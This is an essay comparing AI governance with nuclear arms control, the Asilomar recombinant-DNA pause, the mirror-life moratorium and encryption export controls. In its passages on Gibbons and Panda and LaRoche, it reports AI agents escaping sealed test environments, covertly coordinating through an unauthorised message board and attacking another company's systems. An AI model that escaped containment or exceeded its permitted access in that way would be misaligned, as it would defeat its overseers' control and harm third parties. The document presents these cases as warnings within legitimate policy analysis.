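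The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, greatly expanded the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept the agency's inspections. The five countries that had already tested a bomb could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate on disarmament. So today's system relies on inspection, which Oppenheimer's group had judged insufficient, and barely limits the existing arsenals.

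Hatz reports Boudreaux and colleagues' explanation for why the Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded where the Baruch Plan had failed. In 1946, only the United States had the bomb. By the late 1960s, each superpower could destroy the other, and both gained from keeping the bomb from other countries. On this account, rivals can agree to restrict other countries' weapons long before they accept limits on their own.

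### Three lessons and the evidence for them

The research institute RAND has compared four technologies, which reduces the problem of relying on a single case. Zaidi and Dafoe study one episode, but they look mainly at how people reacted at many separate moments within it and put little weight on its outcome, which gives them more than one observation.

One of their lessons is that a shock can briefly make radical ideas respectable. Bohr's vague proposal brought him under suspicion in 1944, yet less than two years later, after Hiroshima, the State Department published a far more radical one. But by then the war had also ended, governments were founding the United Nations and other new institutions, and atomic scientists had organized themselves into a respected lobby. It is impossible to say how much difference the bomb alone would have made.

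The opportunity was also brief. News of Soviet atomic spies broke in February 1946, before Oppenheimer's group had finished writing. By mid-1946, when Baruch presented his plan, Truman had largely lost interest in a deal.

A second shock, the Soviet test of 1949, pushed policy the other way. In February 1950 *Newsweek* reported that some members of Congress had begun to speculate about preventive war, until then "an almost forbidden subject". Several American generals had favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could arm itself, and Bertrand Russell, a philosopher known for his pacifism, had called for threatening it with war. Shocks seem to help whoever has an extreme proposal ready. An AI disaster might therefore lead to a crash programme or an attack rather than the treaty some people expect.

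Another lesson is that support for international control can be weak or cynical. Baruch preferred no deal to a compromise because he expected the United States to stay ahead for decades. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, wanted political concessions from Moscow in December 1944, demanded a more liberal Soviet government in July 1945, and dropped these conditions in September, just before he retired. In 1947, even Oppenheimer asked the American delegation to withdraw from the talks. There is little doubt that support was fragile, but it is much less certain that this changed the result, since Stalin would still have refused if American support had been firm.

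Cynical supporters were still useful. Byrnes supported cooperation only after threats had failed, but without him there would have been no committee and no report. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that advocates need such people in their coalition but should expect to lose their support.

### Szilard, Groves and secrecy

The remaining lesson, that secrecy damages deliberation, comes from a longer history. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, tried to organize secrecy before any government did. Early in 1939 he asked colleagues in the United States and France to stop publishing their work on fission, but a group in Paris published anyway. That summer Szilard drafted the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that warned Roosevelt that Germany might build atomic bombs and helped start the American project.

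Katja Grace studied Szilard's campaign in 2015 as a possible precedent for people worried about AI. According to Hatz, she judged its success limited or ambiguous at best. Szilard's efforts probably contributed to later, stricter censorship, and they made physicists think harder about the uses of their research. It is hard to conclude more because he both slowed the spread of the science and urged a government to build the weapon.

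Ord notes that Soviet spies obtained key ideas from the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb programme, despite the government's elaborate security. He therefore rejects the idea that AI developers can put off safety research until they are close to very powerful systems and then finish it while they hold a secret lead. If AI ideas leaked at a similar rate, those developers would have almost no lead.

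Inside the American government, secrecy made it hard to correct a bad estimate. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need about twenty years to build a bomb, but it needed only four. His confidence came partly from a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, and because he would not disclose it, outsiders could not examine his reasoning. Bush and Szilard both thought the Soviet Union could find good ore and move faster, but the project's secrecy rules kept them from making their case. Secrecy hampered military planners even more. In January 1946 they planned an attack on 17 Soviet cities that called for 196 bombs, but the United States had only about seven at the end of that year.

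Groves could also misjudge what to keep secret. In August 1945 he approved a public history of the project, partly to show scientists what they were free to discuss. The Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in translation. Groves had a reference to an unexpected problem in the Hanford reactors removed from the second edition, but Soviet readers compared the two editions and found the deleted reference.

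This is strong evidence that secrecy made American estimates worse, but better estimates might not have made the world safer. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that credible news of Soviet progress might have persuaded the United States to attack before 1949. They also point out that secret talks can let leaders make gestures that a hostile public would punish, such as President Nixon's overture to China.

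### What Hatz found in 43 works

Hatz identifies four problem areas in the literature that applies such episodes to AI. Some authors, including Ord and Grace, study how people first recognize and try to control a transformative technology. Others apply Cold War thinking about deterrence and arms races. Many look for international institutions to copy, especially the IAEA and the NPT. The newest work concerns domestic safety rules and draws on reactor regulation, accident reporting and laws that make a plant's operator liable for an accident up to a fixed limit.

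An "IAEA for AI" is probably the best-known of these ideas. Horowitz and Kahn note that Sam Altman and others at OpenAI have called for an agency on that scale. Most of the academic work Hatz reviews is cautious about the idea. The IAEA has often struggled to enforce its rules, and an AI agency would have to monitor software that changes quickly and belongs mostly to private companies. Several authors would rather combine parts of different bodies, including those for aviation and climate science.

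Hatz argues, against critics who often say that such differences make the comparison useless, that they rule out copying a policy but leave three other uses. Nuclear strategy supplies concepts, such as deterrence, that help people say exactly how rivalry over AI differs from rivalry over bombs. Failed policies supply warnings. The record of what officials once seriously considered makes bold options easier to discuss. For example, Emery-Xu and colleagues have revived the Acheson-Lilienthal idea of international control for new technologies.

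The argument works best as support for considering bold options, because sensible officials did once propose handing over a monopoly, whether or not AI resembles uranium. Warnings from the plan are harder to apply to AI because they depend on why it failed. Boudreaux and colleagues believe the Soviet Union rejected Baruch's plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and they warn against AI agreements that would look the same to a rival. That advice is sensible if the plan failed because of its terms. But if Stalin would have refused any terms, as Zaidi and Dafoe think likely, the episode offers little guidance on how to word an offer to a more flexible government.

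Hatz's sample also leans towards people who find the analogy useful, because it included only works that engaged with a nuclear case or theory and made recommendations for AI. An author who looked at nuclear history and drew no recommendations from it would not appear among the 43.

### Chips as uranium

Many of the newer proposals depend on a comparison between the material in a bomb and the computer chips that train AI models. A nuclear weapon requires enriched uranium or plutonium, and both are hard to produce, so inspectors concentrate on them. Developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) need very large numbers of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues (2024) see chips as a better point of control than data or algorithms, because chips are physical and their supply chain is concentrated. The table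 sets out the comparison, including the two points where Sastry and colleagues say it fails.

| Nuclear weapons | AI | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Every bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium | Training a frontier model needs many advanced chips | Yes |
| Few countries can produce the material | Few companies can produce the chips | Yes |
| Bomb-grade uranium is much more enriched than ordinary reactor fuel | The same chips can train a harmless model or a dangerous one | No |
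| The material is radioactive | Chips are not | No, so hidden chips are harder to detect |
| Each further bomb uses up more material | Anyone who has a trained model can copy it | No |

The biggest weakness in the comparison between nuclear material and AI is that AI models can be easily copied. The IAEA counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. A thief with 80 kilograms could make about ten bombs before needing more plutonium, but a thief who steals a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, can keep copying them for almost nothing. Running the copies still takes chips, so hardware controls would limit how many the thief could use at once, but they could not recover the stolen model. Controls on chips are therefore much more useful before a model is trained than after its weights have leaked or its developer has published them.

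Controlling the uranium supply was not a clear success. In December 1945 Groves claimed that the United States and its partners controlled 97% of the world's uranium output, but the Soviet Union had a bomb less than four years later. Control of existing production did not stop a large, determined country from finding other ore, and a country cut off from advanced chips might likewise build its own factories. Restrictions can still buy time, but the people relying on them could overestimate how much, as Groves did.

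Supporters of international AI governance have proposed several designs. In O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), member countries would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI and limit non-members' access to chips. Emery-Xu and colleagues propose an "NPT+", which would let a limited number of actors have advanced AI under rules on its use. Both could divide the world into countries that have the technology and countries that don't, as many governments have long complained the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) does.

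Mauricio Baker, who studied nuclear verification in 2023 for lessons on AI treaties, is fairly hopeful that compliance can be checked. According to Hatz, Baker thinks the difficulties could shrink to a level that nuclear inspectors have handled before, if inspectors concentrate on chips and governments develop the methods early. This claim is about large training projects and does not help with a model that has already spread.

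### From mutual assured destruction to mutual assured AI malfunction

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each came to have enough well-protected nuclear weapons to destroy the other even after a surprise attack. Neither could gain by striking first, a situation strategists called mutual assured destruction. In 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the idea to AI as "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. In Hatz's summary of the argument, a state that built superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might be able to dominate all the others, so its rivals would have a strong reason to disable the computing facilities it needed before it succeeded. If every state knows that its own facilities are vulnerable, none has much to gain from trying to build superintelligence.

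The two kinds of deterrence differ in who has to act first. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, so a rival that does nothing is safe. Under MAIM, a state has to be willing to attack a project that has not yet harmed anyone. This is closer to the preventive war that some American generals wanted in the 1940s, which the United States never launched even though it alone had the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe list several reasons: the public was tired of war, planners did not know where many Soviet facilities were, and an attack would probably have led to a general war with millions of deaths. Leaders might be readier to order a cyberattack on a data centre, which would be much less drastic. They would still need to know where the project was and how close it was to success, and American intelligence knew neither about the Soviet bomb project in 1949.

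Nuclear deterrence also gives each side a point at which it can stop building weapons. Once a country can retaliate after any attack, more bombs add little. Zaidi and Dafoe see no such point for AI, where every further advance may bring an advantage. A state might then keep racing in small steps, none of them alarming enough to justify sabotage.

Baum and colleagues (2022) describe a form of deterrence in which states threaten to retaliate against anyone who attacks essential AI infrastructure, which could let rival AI powers coexist in relative peace. If those threats are credible, sabotaging this infrastructure, as MAIM relies on states being able to do, becomes too dangerous. The nuclear analogy alone therefore cannot settle whether vulnerable data centres would make peace more or less stable.

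In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, the columnist Andreas Kluth defends the use of Cold War ideas but prefers a more frightening one for the AI race, the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Rivals who face each other repeatedly can settle into stable habits, as the superpowers eventually did, but Kluth sees nothing stable about AI, which is changing within months. The strategist Thomas Schelling imagined two enemies holding matches in a room full of petrol. Neither can credibly threaten to strike a match, but each can raise the risk of an accident. If Kluth is right, an exchange of sabotage could escalate even though neither side wanted it to.

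### The dispute of 2026

By 2026 heads of AI companies were using the nuclear comparison. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had likened the most powerful AI systems to nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon. In *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, Ivo Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO, accepts such statements. He argues that governments do not let private companies build or sell nuclear weapons, so they should not leave a technology that its own makers call comparably dangerous almost unregulated.

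In September Panda and Christopher LaRoche, a fellow in nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment, argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the analogy makes nuclear governance look better than it was. In their essay, which Minval Politika carried in Russian, they accept that the record looks impressive. Only nine countries have the bomb today, while President John F. Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have it within a decade. But they argue that many countries stopped for reasons that had little to do with international institutions. South Korea and Taiwan gave way to American pressure, Sweden and Switzerland balked at the cost, and Israeli air strikes destroyed the Iraqi and Syrian programmes. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were determined to build a bomb and succeeded.

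Panda and LaRoche are just as sceptical about the 81 years without nuclear war. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials planned an invasion of Cuba without knowing how many Soviet nuclear weapons were there, and a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo. Luck may explain much of a record that includes such episodes. This is a good reason not to treat the nuclear system as a proven template, but the system may still have helped. For instance, the United States may have found it easier to press an ally once a treaty had set a common standard.

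Panda and LaRoche add that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima. In 2026 several companies disclosed that their models had got out of test environments and onto the internet, but these incidents caused no large-scale harm and seemed remote to most people. Panda and LaRoche doubt that the incidents will produce lasting political pressure. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian account of their essay, also reports their point that AI models, unlike bomb material, can be copied and adapted.

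Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares AI with nuclear weapons mainly to show which safeguards AI lacks. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide almost alone to release a model that might eventually harm millions. But a president has to win an election, Congress can impeach a president, and officers can refuse an illegal order, while nothing similar restrains the head of an AI company. Nuclear-armed states also go to great lengths to keep their weapons safe, secure and under control, a practice the American military calls "surety". AI companies, by contrast, make money by distributing their product as widely as they can.

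One of Gibbons's examples is an OpenAI test from July 2026. The company put tens of thousands of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, in a sealed environment and gave them a task that its designers thought impossible. The agents set up an unauthorized message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They then escaped through a software flaw and attacked another company, Hugging Face, to get the information they needed. Nuclear weapons do not try to escape from storage, so physical security that works for them may be inadequate for AI. Gibbons wants tighter test environments, oversight of every developer and, where necessary, delays before release.

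Daalder and his opponents disagree less than their titles suggest. Daalder asks whether governments should control the technology, while Panda and LaRoche ask whether nuclear institutions show them how, so one can easily accept both arguments. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI domestically is more urgent than international frameworks, and much of what Daalder and Gibbons ask for could also start at the domestic level.

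The sharper disagreement is with people who oppose any agreement. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) starts from AI's potential to make a state much more powerful. American sceptics thought similarly about the bomb. Groves told Congress in 1946 that if atomic weapons were to exist, "we must have the best, the biggest and the most". His policy depended on a long American lead, but the Soviet test ended that lead in 1949. People who want the United States to win an AI race without agreements also have to estimate how long its lead would last.

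Verification is one subject on which Panda thinks nuclear history is still useful. Panda and a co-author, James McKeon, complain that people working on AI often confuse IAEA inspections with arms control verification. IAEA inspectors check that civilian nuclear material inside one country stays civilian. In arms control, two or more governments check one another's compliance with agreed limits. These checks can be highly intrusive, as under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, or entirely remote, as with the sensors that detect nuclear tests. An inspector who audits a data centre for a national regulator does something like the IAEA's work. An agreement between the United States and China to limit AI training would need verification of the arms control kind, and each government would worry about what the inspectors might learn.

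Panda and McKeon think the main obstacles have always been political, but they advise specialists to prepare the technical work before a political opportunity appears. Oppenheimer's group had done detailed technical work before the 1946 talks, which still failed. Even well-prepared governments may agree only to limits they can verify without allowing inspectors into their countries. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the American and Soviet disagreement over a complete ban on nuclear tests came down to how many inspections to allow each year. Moscow would accept three, and Washington wanted at least seven. That summer the two governments banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which each could detect from a distance, and went on testing underground.

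## The Asilomar moratorium and its reuse for mirror life and AI

In 1939 Szilard failed to persuade physicists to stop publishing their work on fission. In 1974 a group of biologists made a harder request, asking their colleagues to stop certain experiments, and most complied. The pause led to a meeting at the Asilomar conference centre in California, and that meeting became the standard example of scientists restraining themselves. By 2026 people were citing it as a precedent for AI and for mirror life, a kind of organism that nobody has yet made.

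### The letter and the meeting

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. Inside a bacterium, it multiplies as the bacterium divides, so one experiment can create a new strain that reproduces by itself.

Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen developed the recombinant DNA technique in California in the early 1970s. As The Scientist's *Another Asilomar?* recalls, people feared that altered *E. coli*, which laboratories used constantly, might spread cancer. Others worried that dangerous bacteria would become resistant to antibiotics. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, gathered a few colleagues to discuss the risks. One of them, David Baltimore, remembered concluding that there were experiments "we didn't want to see … done at all", according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*.

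In July 1974 the group published a letter in three leading journals asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until someone had assessed the risks. One gave bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and the other inserted DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause tumours. The work needed only ordinary benchtop equipment, so nobody could have policed the pause, but biologists widely accepted it.

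In February 1975 some 140 scientists met at Asilomar to decide how to resume recombinant DNA research. *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that researchers build containment into the design of every experiment and make it as strong as the estimated risk required. It described four levels of containment, each adding to the one before.

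| Level | Kind of experiment | Some of the precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards are well understood and very small | Lab coats; no eating, drinking or smoking |
| Low | A new strain, but probably no more harmful than the original | Restricted access; safety cabinets for work that makes droplets |
| Moderate | The result might cause disease or disrupt an ecosystem | Gloves; low air pressure, so that air flows into the room; weakened bacteria |
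| High | The harm could be severe | Air locks, showers, treatment of waste and exhaust air |

The summary statement relied more on biological barriers than physical ones, because physical barriers fail when people are careless. Researchers would use bacteria and DNA carriers that should not survive outside a laboratory, even if a technician took them home on a sleeve. The statement still ruled out a few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, whatever the precautions.

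The participants disagreed about how large the risks were, but few thought there were none. A graded scheme let them agree on a procedure while they still argued about particular experiments. They expected to match some experiments to the wrong level of containment and wanted the matches reviewed from time to time, much as Collingridge recommended five years later.

In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, turned the scheme into official guidelines, which specified four levels of physical containment and three grades of weakened host bacteria. The guidelines covered only research that NIH funded. NIH relaxed them over the following years as evidence grew that most of the experiments were safer than people had feared.

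### What Asilomar left out

The organizers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda because biologists knew how to run a safe laboratory but had no special authority on those questions. But the Soviet Union was then starting a secret programme to use genetic engineering in weapons, and guidelines for American grant holders could not stop it.

The public was also missing from the meeting, where nearly everyone worked in the life sciences. People who lived near the laboratories got their say a year later in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a facility for recombinant DNA research. On the evening NIH announced its guidelines, Mayor Alfred Vellucci opened a hearing on the subject. "No one person or group has a monopoly on the interests at stake," he said.

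The city set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, whose members included a nurse, a nun, an engineer and a former mayor. It met twice a week that autumn, questioned scientists from Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and staged debates between supporters of rival safety rules. The city threatened to ban the research if the board could not agree on rules acceptable to the council, which gave the scientists good reason to cooperate. In February 1977 the council passed an ordinance allowing the research to proceed.

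A July 2026 opinion piece in the Observer calls the board's safeguards strikingly similar to Asilomar's, while Issues in Science and Technology stresses that Cambridge went further than the federal government. Both descriptions fit, because the city kept the scientists' approach to containment and added a biohazards committee and regular inspections. At least six other American cities held similar debates.

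Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry, and both articles partly credit the clear rules. That may be right, but companies also had reason to settle there because of the two universities. It is safer to conclude only that local regulation did not drive the industry away.

### The concept and its critics

The reusable concept is a pause by the researchers themselves, followed by rules graded by hazard. Fountain (2026), in *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause in scientific research*, describes the difficulty as a collective action problem in which nobody wants to slow down unless everyone does. The 1974 request was easier to accept because it covered particular experiments rather than a whole field, and because the people asking were leaders of the field who would lose time themselves. The graded rules then gave almost everyone a way to resume work.

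It also helped that few laboratories had mastered the technique and no company was yet selling anything made with it. Many of the researchers depended on public grants, so NIH could enforce the rules by withholding money. And most of the feared harms looked containable, so a pause of months seemed long enough.

Several historians think Asilomar gets too much praise. Sheldon Krimsky, who sat on the Cambridge board and later wrote *Genetic Alchemy* (1982), a history of the controversy, was among those who faulted the scientists for reducing a broad public question to one of laboratory safety. An article in *Issues in Science and Technology* argues that self-policing was a small part of the process, and that voluntary moratoria have rarely, if ever, been enough. Some biologists thought the scientists had been too cautious, including James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter but came to regret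 it as an overreaction.

Asilomar's defenders can reply that the larger process began with the letter. Without it, NIH would probably not have had guidelines ready by June 1976, and Vellucci might have had nothing to hold a hearing about. The narrow agenda also helped, since a meeting that tried to settle weapons, ethics and safety in a few days might have settled none of them. These are good arguments for the pause as a first step, but they do not show that biologists could have managed without NIH's money or the city's inspectors, because a voluntary pause cannot stop a researcher who ignores it.

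It is harder to say whether the pause prevented any harm. No known epidemic has come from recombinant DNA, but later evidence of low risk suggests there might have been none even without the pause.

### Mirror life

Many molecules come in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed nucleotides. A mirror organism would reverse all of these molecules. Evolution works in small steps and could not make such a change, so a mirror organism could only come from a laboratory.

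In December 2024, 38 scientists asked that nobody make a mirror bacterium. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), a four-page article in *Science* accompanied by a 299-page technical report, explains that immune defences depend heavily on the shape of molecules. In experiments, mirror proteins resist being cut into the fragments that alert the immune system, and they do not reliably trigger antibodies. A mirror bacterium that entered a person, another animal or a plant through a small wound might therefore multiply unchecked. The viruses that normally attack bacteria could not infect it. Fewer nutrients would be available to it than to ordinary bacteria, but *E. coli* can grow on nutrients that have no handedness, and a mirror version could do the same.

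Much of this is extrapolation, since nobody can find out whether a mirror bacterium would spread through the wild without first making one.

The signatories were well placed to judge the technology. They included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies, according to an article two of them wrote for Think Global Health. Some had wanted to build mirror organisms themselves, and Kate Adamala, the first author, had been one of four lead scientists on a large US government grant for mirror-cell research. Another signatory, the geneticist George Church, had given an interview for MIRI's *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), in which Katja Grace set out to check whether the success story about Asilomar was true and to learn what it might teach people worried about AI.

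Adamala and colleagues adopted part of the Asilomar approach but rejected its main safeguard, biological containment. Scientists could make a mirror bacterium dependent on a nutrient found only in laboratories, much as the 1975 statement proposed for ordinary bacteria. But the bacterium might evolve out of that dependence, anyone who obtained it could engineer the dependence away, and others could copy the method without including the safeguard. Mirror antibiotics might protect some patients, but nobody could treat whole ecosystems. The 1975 statement completely banned only a handful of experiments, and Adamala and colleagues propose extending such a ban to all mirror organisms.

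They wanted funders to refuse such work and governments to stop anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They did not want new limits on making individual mirror molecules, which can make long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

Institutions have since adopted parts of this programme. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, by hosts of a Singapore meeting on the subject in September 2026, lists the main steps. In March a scientific board advising the UN secretary-general called the risks "extraordinarily high" and recommended a global forum. UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a worldwide precautionary moratorium. Scientists have also met in Manchester and Paris.

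The most concrete step came in July, in the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). A footnote places the creation of mirror organisms in a category of research that federal agencies may not fund. A scientist whose federally funded project falls into that category must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Failing to recognize and report it can lead to a loss of eligibility for federal life-science grants for up to five years. As in 1976, the government enforces its rules through funding. The policy does not ban privately funded work, though officials are to look into further measures, and there is no binding global ban. The policy also does not restrict most purely computational research.

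*A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein 2026), published by RAND on 17 November, reports that nobody has made a mirror organism so far. The moratorium has held, as a columnist for the Indian newspaper Mint concludes, but this is not very informative because nobody could have broken it yet. The biologists of 2024 gave up a goal they thought was at least ten years away, whereas those of 1974 gave up experiments they could have done the next week.

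There are also signs of strain. Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, summarizing another RAND report, notes that some laboratories have said they aim to build a viable mirror cell. It warns that there would be few reliable signs that someone was getting close. Earlier in 2026, a team in Minnesota assembled SpudCell, a synthetic cell of ordinary handedness that copied its genome, grew and divided for a few generations. The same skills would help someone trying to make mirror life.

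Where to stop research leading to mirror life remains disputed. John Glass, one of the signatories, says that pretty much everyone agrees mirror life is "a very, very bad idea". Ireland (2026) quotes him in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, then explains that preventing it is harder than one might think. More than 20 approved medicines already contain at least one right-handed amino acid, and a ban that covered too much of the earlier research would obstruct the search for more. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* finds no established way of deciding which research to restrict and which only to monitor. The Singapore hosts suggest increasing scrutiny as work gets closer to a self-replicating organism. If governments did this, they would be applying the graded part of Asilomar's approach to the steps leading to a forbidden experiment.

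### The 2026 calls to slow AI

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with technological risks, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training more powerful AI models. Thousands signed it, but development continued. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that Dario Amodei did not think slowing down made much sense then, because models were too weak to act as coherent agents or do serious damage.

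By 2026 Amodei had changed his mind. In June, Anthropic called for slowing or suspending AI development, and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a petition asking for government help in pacing it, according to AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026). On 12 September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can catch up. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, agreed within a day, and Demis Hassabis supported the general direction.

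The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes the plan. Each company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for the others, and Altman said OpenAI would adopt it too.

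Journalists soon brought up Asilomar. Fountain's radio report said that biologists had solved the same collective action problem there. El Español's *Moratorias a la ciencia* (2026) emphasized the differences. It argued that an academy and scientists who understood the technique raised the alarm in 1975, whereas in 2026 very rich businessmen were warning about systems that only their own companies controlled. This is a little unfair to Amodei, a former biologist who has worked on AI since 2014, and it overlooks the employees' petition. But it identifies a real conflict of interest that Berg, who had no shareholders, did not have.

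The column also cites economist Paul Krugman's suggestion that Musk and Altman may have changed their minds because they expected Democrats to win control of Congress. If so, they resemble Byrnes in 1945, whose support for international control was useful but temporary.

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Mirror life, 2024 | AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request | Postpone certain experiments | Never make a mirror organism | Improve models more slowly |
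| Cost of complying | Months of delay | A distant goal | Revenue and market position now |
| Main source of money | Public grants | Public grants | Investors and customers |
| Rivalry between states | Little in open research | None known | United States and China |
| Could containment make it safe? | For most experiments | Probably not | Disputed |

The call for pacing AI differs from the Asilomar moratorium most in what it asks for. A biologist in 1974 knew whether a planned experiment was on the moratorium's list. Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress, so a company could believe it was complying while a competitor believed that the company was racing. The outside evaluators are meant to deal with this, but they would need an agreed standard for what counts as too fast.

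Commercial interests make agreement harder. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* observes that scientific rivals may restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do, and cites Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus. When Amodei published his essay, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public, and Anthropic did so in November. Unlike the biologists, AI companies also face the risk, raised in The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*, that antitrust authorities might treat a joint slowdown as illegal collusion.

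President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown for fear of falling behind China. Amodei himself insists that China must not overtake the United States and its allies, and he would restrict its access to advanced chips, a position Beijing could see as another Baruch Plan.

A pause can even speed up a rival. Some journals eventually withheld papers on fission, as Szilard had wanted. The Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov and his colleagues noticed the missing papers, took their absence as confirmation that a bomb was possible, and pressed Moscow harder to act.

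The columnist in Mint names five conditions that made the mirror-life moratorium work: agreement that the harm could not be contained, no commercial investment in the dangerous capability, a small community, no state competing to be first, and pioneers willing to give up their own work. He argues that AI meets none of them, and that a broad AI pause would also slow the many sciences that now depend on it. One case cannot show that all five are necessary, and Asilomar suggests they are not. The biologists of 1974 thought they could contain most of the harm, and they meant only to postpone their work. A temporary pause therefore seems to need less agreement than a permanent ban. This makes the first and last conditions easier for AI to meet, but commercial investment, the number of developers and the rivalry with China remain obstacles.

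AI companies also have no equivalent of NIH, a single funder that can enforce voluntary rules. Amodei seems to accept that something else must fill that role. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned to principles for legislation, including a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. This proposal is closer to Asilomar than the September essay was, because it ties a pause of known length to a specific step.

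The Observer piece instead proposes following Cambridge's example by holding citizens' assemblies on AI in town halls and libraries. These assemblies could tell legislators what people will tolerate, but they would have less leverage than Cambridge's 1976 board. Cambridge could refuse to allow Harvard's laboratory, which would have contained the organisms that worried people. But residents of a town that refuses a data centre can still use models trained elsewhere.

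## Comparing many technologies to find what makes control possible

The columnist drew five conditions for a successful moratorium from a single case, mirror life. Such a list is easy to write after a success, but to find out which conditions matter, researchers also need cases in which a condition was missing or control failed. Some have therefore compared several technologies, in collections ranging from four to about 160.

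### Vermeer's four technologies

Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, compared nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering for RAND. He chose them mainly because influential people were already proposing to govern AI as one of these had been governed, and partly because they differ widely. Among other features, he compared whether each technology is dual-use, meaning that it has civilian benefits but can also do serious harm, which in these studies usually means military use. The last row of the table summarizes his account of how people tried to control each technology.

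| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dual-use | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hard for newcomers to develop | Yes | Less so over time | No | No |
| Physical assets that can be controlled | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attempted control | Treaties and inspections | Standards set by engineers and companies | Export controls, which failed | A voluntary pause, then guidelines |

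Vermeer matches these models to three possible futures for AI. If AI is dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on hardware that inspectors can monitor, an agency like the IAEA might work. If it poses little risk, governments could leave most of the rules to private bodies, as the United States did with the internet. Governments would then have less control, and the engineers who set internet standards once refused an American request to make lawful surveillance easier. If AI is dangerous but cheap to develop, his model is genetic engineering, where trusted scientific bodies helped researchers agree on rules. He warns against repeating what happened with encryption.

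Until the 1970s, hardly anyone outside government used encryption. Then academics invented public-key cryptography, in which anyone can lock a message with a published key but only the holder of a matching secret key can open it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, feared losing access to them. It tried to stop public funding of the research and warned an engineering society that a symposium on the subject would break arms export rules. After bad press and hearings in Congress, the agency began talking to academics in 1979, and they agreed on a limited security review of research.

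That agreement did not last, as banks, shops and hospitals came to need encryption online while the government still classed it as a munition and restricted exports of strong encryption. In 1996 a National Academies report concluded that the advantages of wider use outweighed the disadvantages. Within a few years, legislation and free-speech lawsuits helped end most of the controls. The controls had probably slowed the spread of strong encryption, but the determined users who worried the NSA most could still get it, and American software companies lost business to foreign rivals. Engineers had also built weak "export-grade" encryption into common standards, and researchers were still finding security holes linked to it in 2023.

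Vermeer gives two reasons for the failure. Software and knowledge are hard to contain, and the government lost the agreement of the people it was trying to regulate. The history does not show which mattered more, because commercial demand grew over the same years and made both problems worse.

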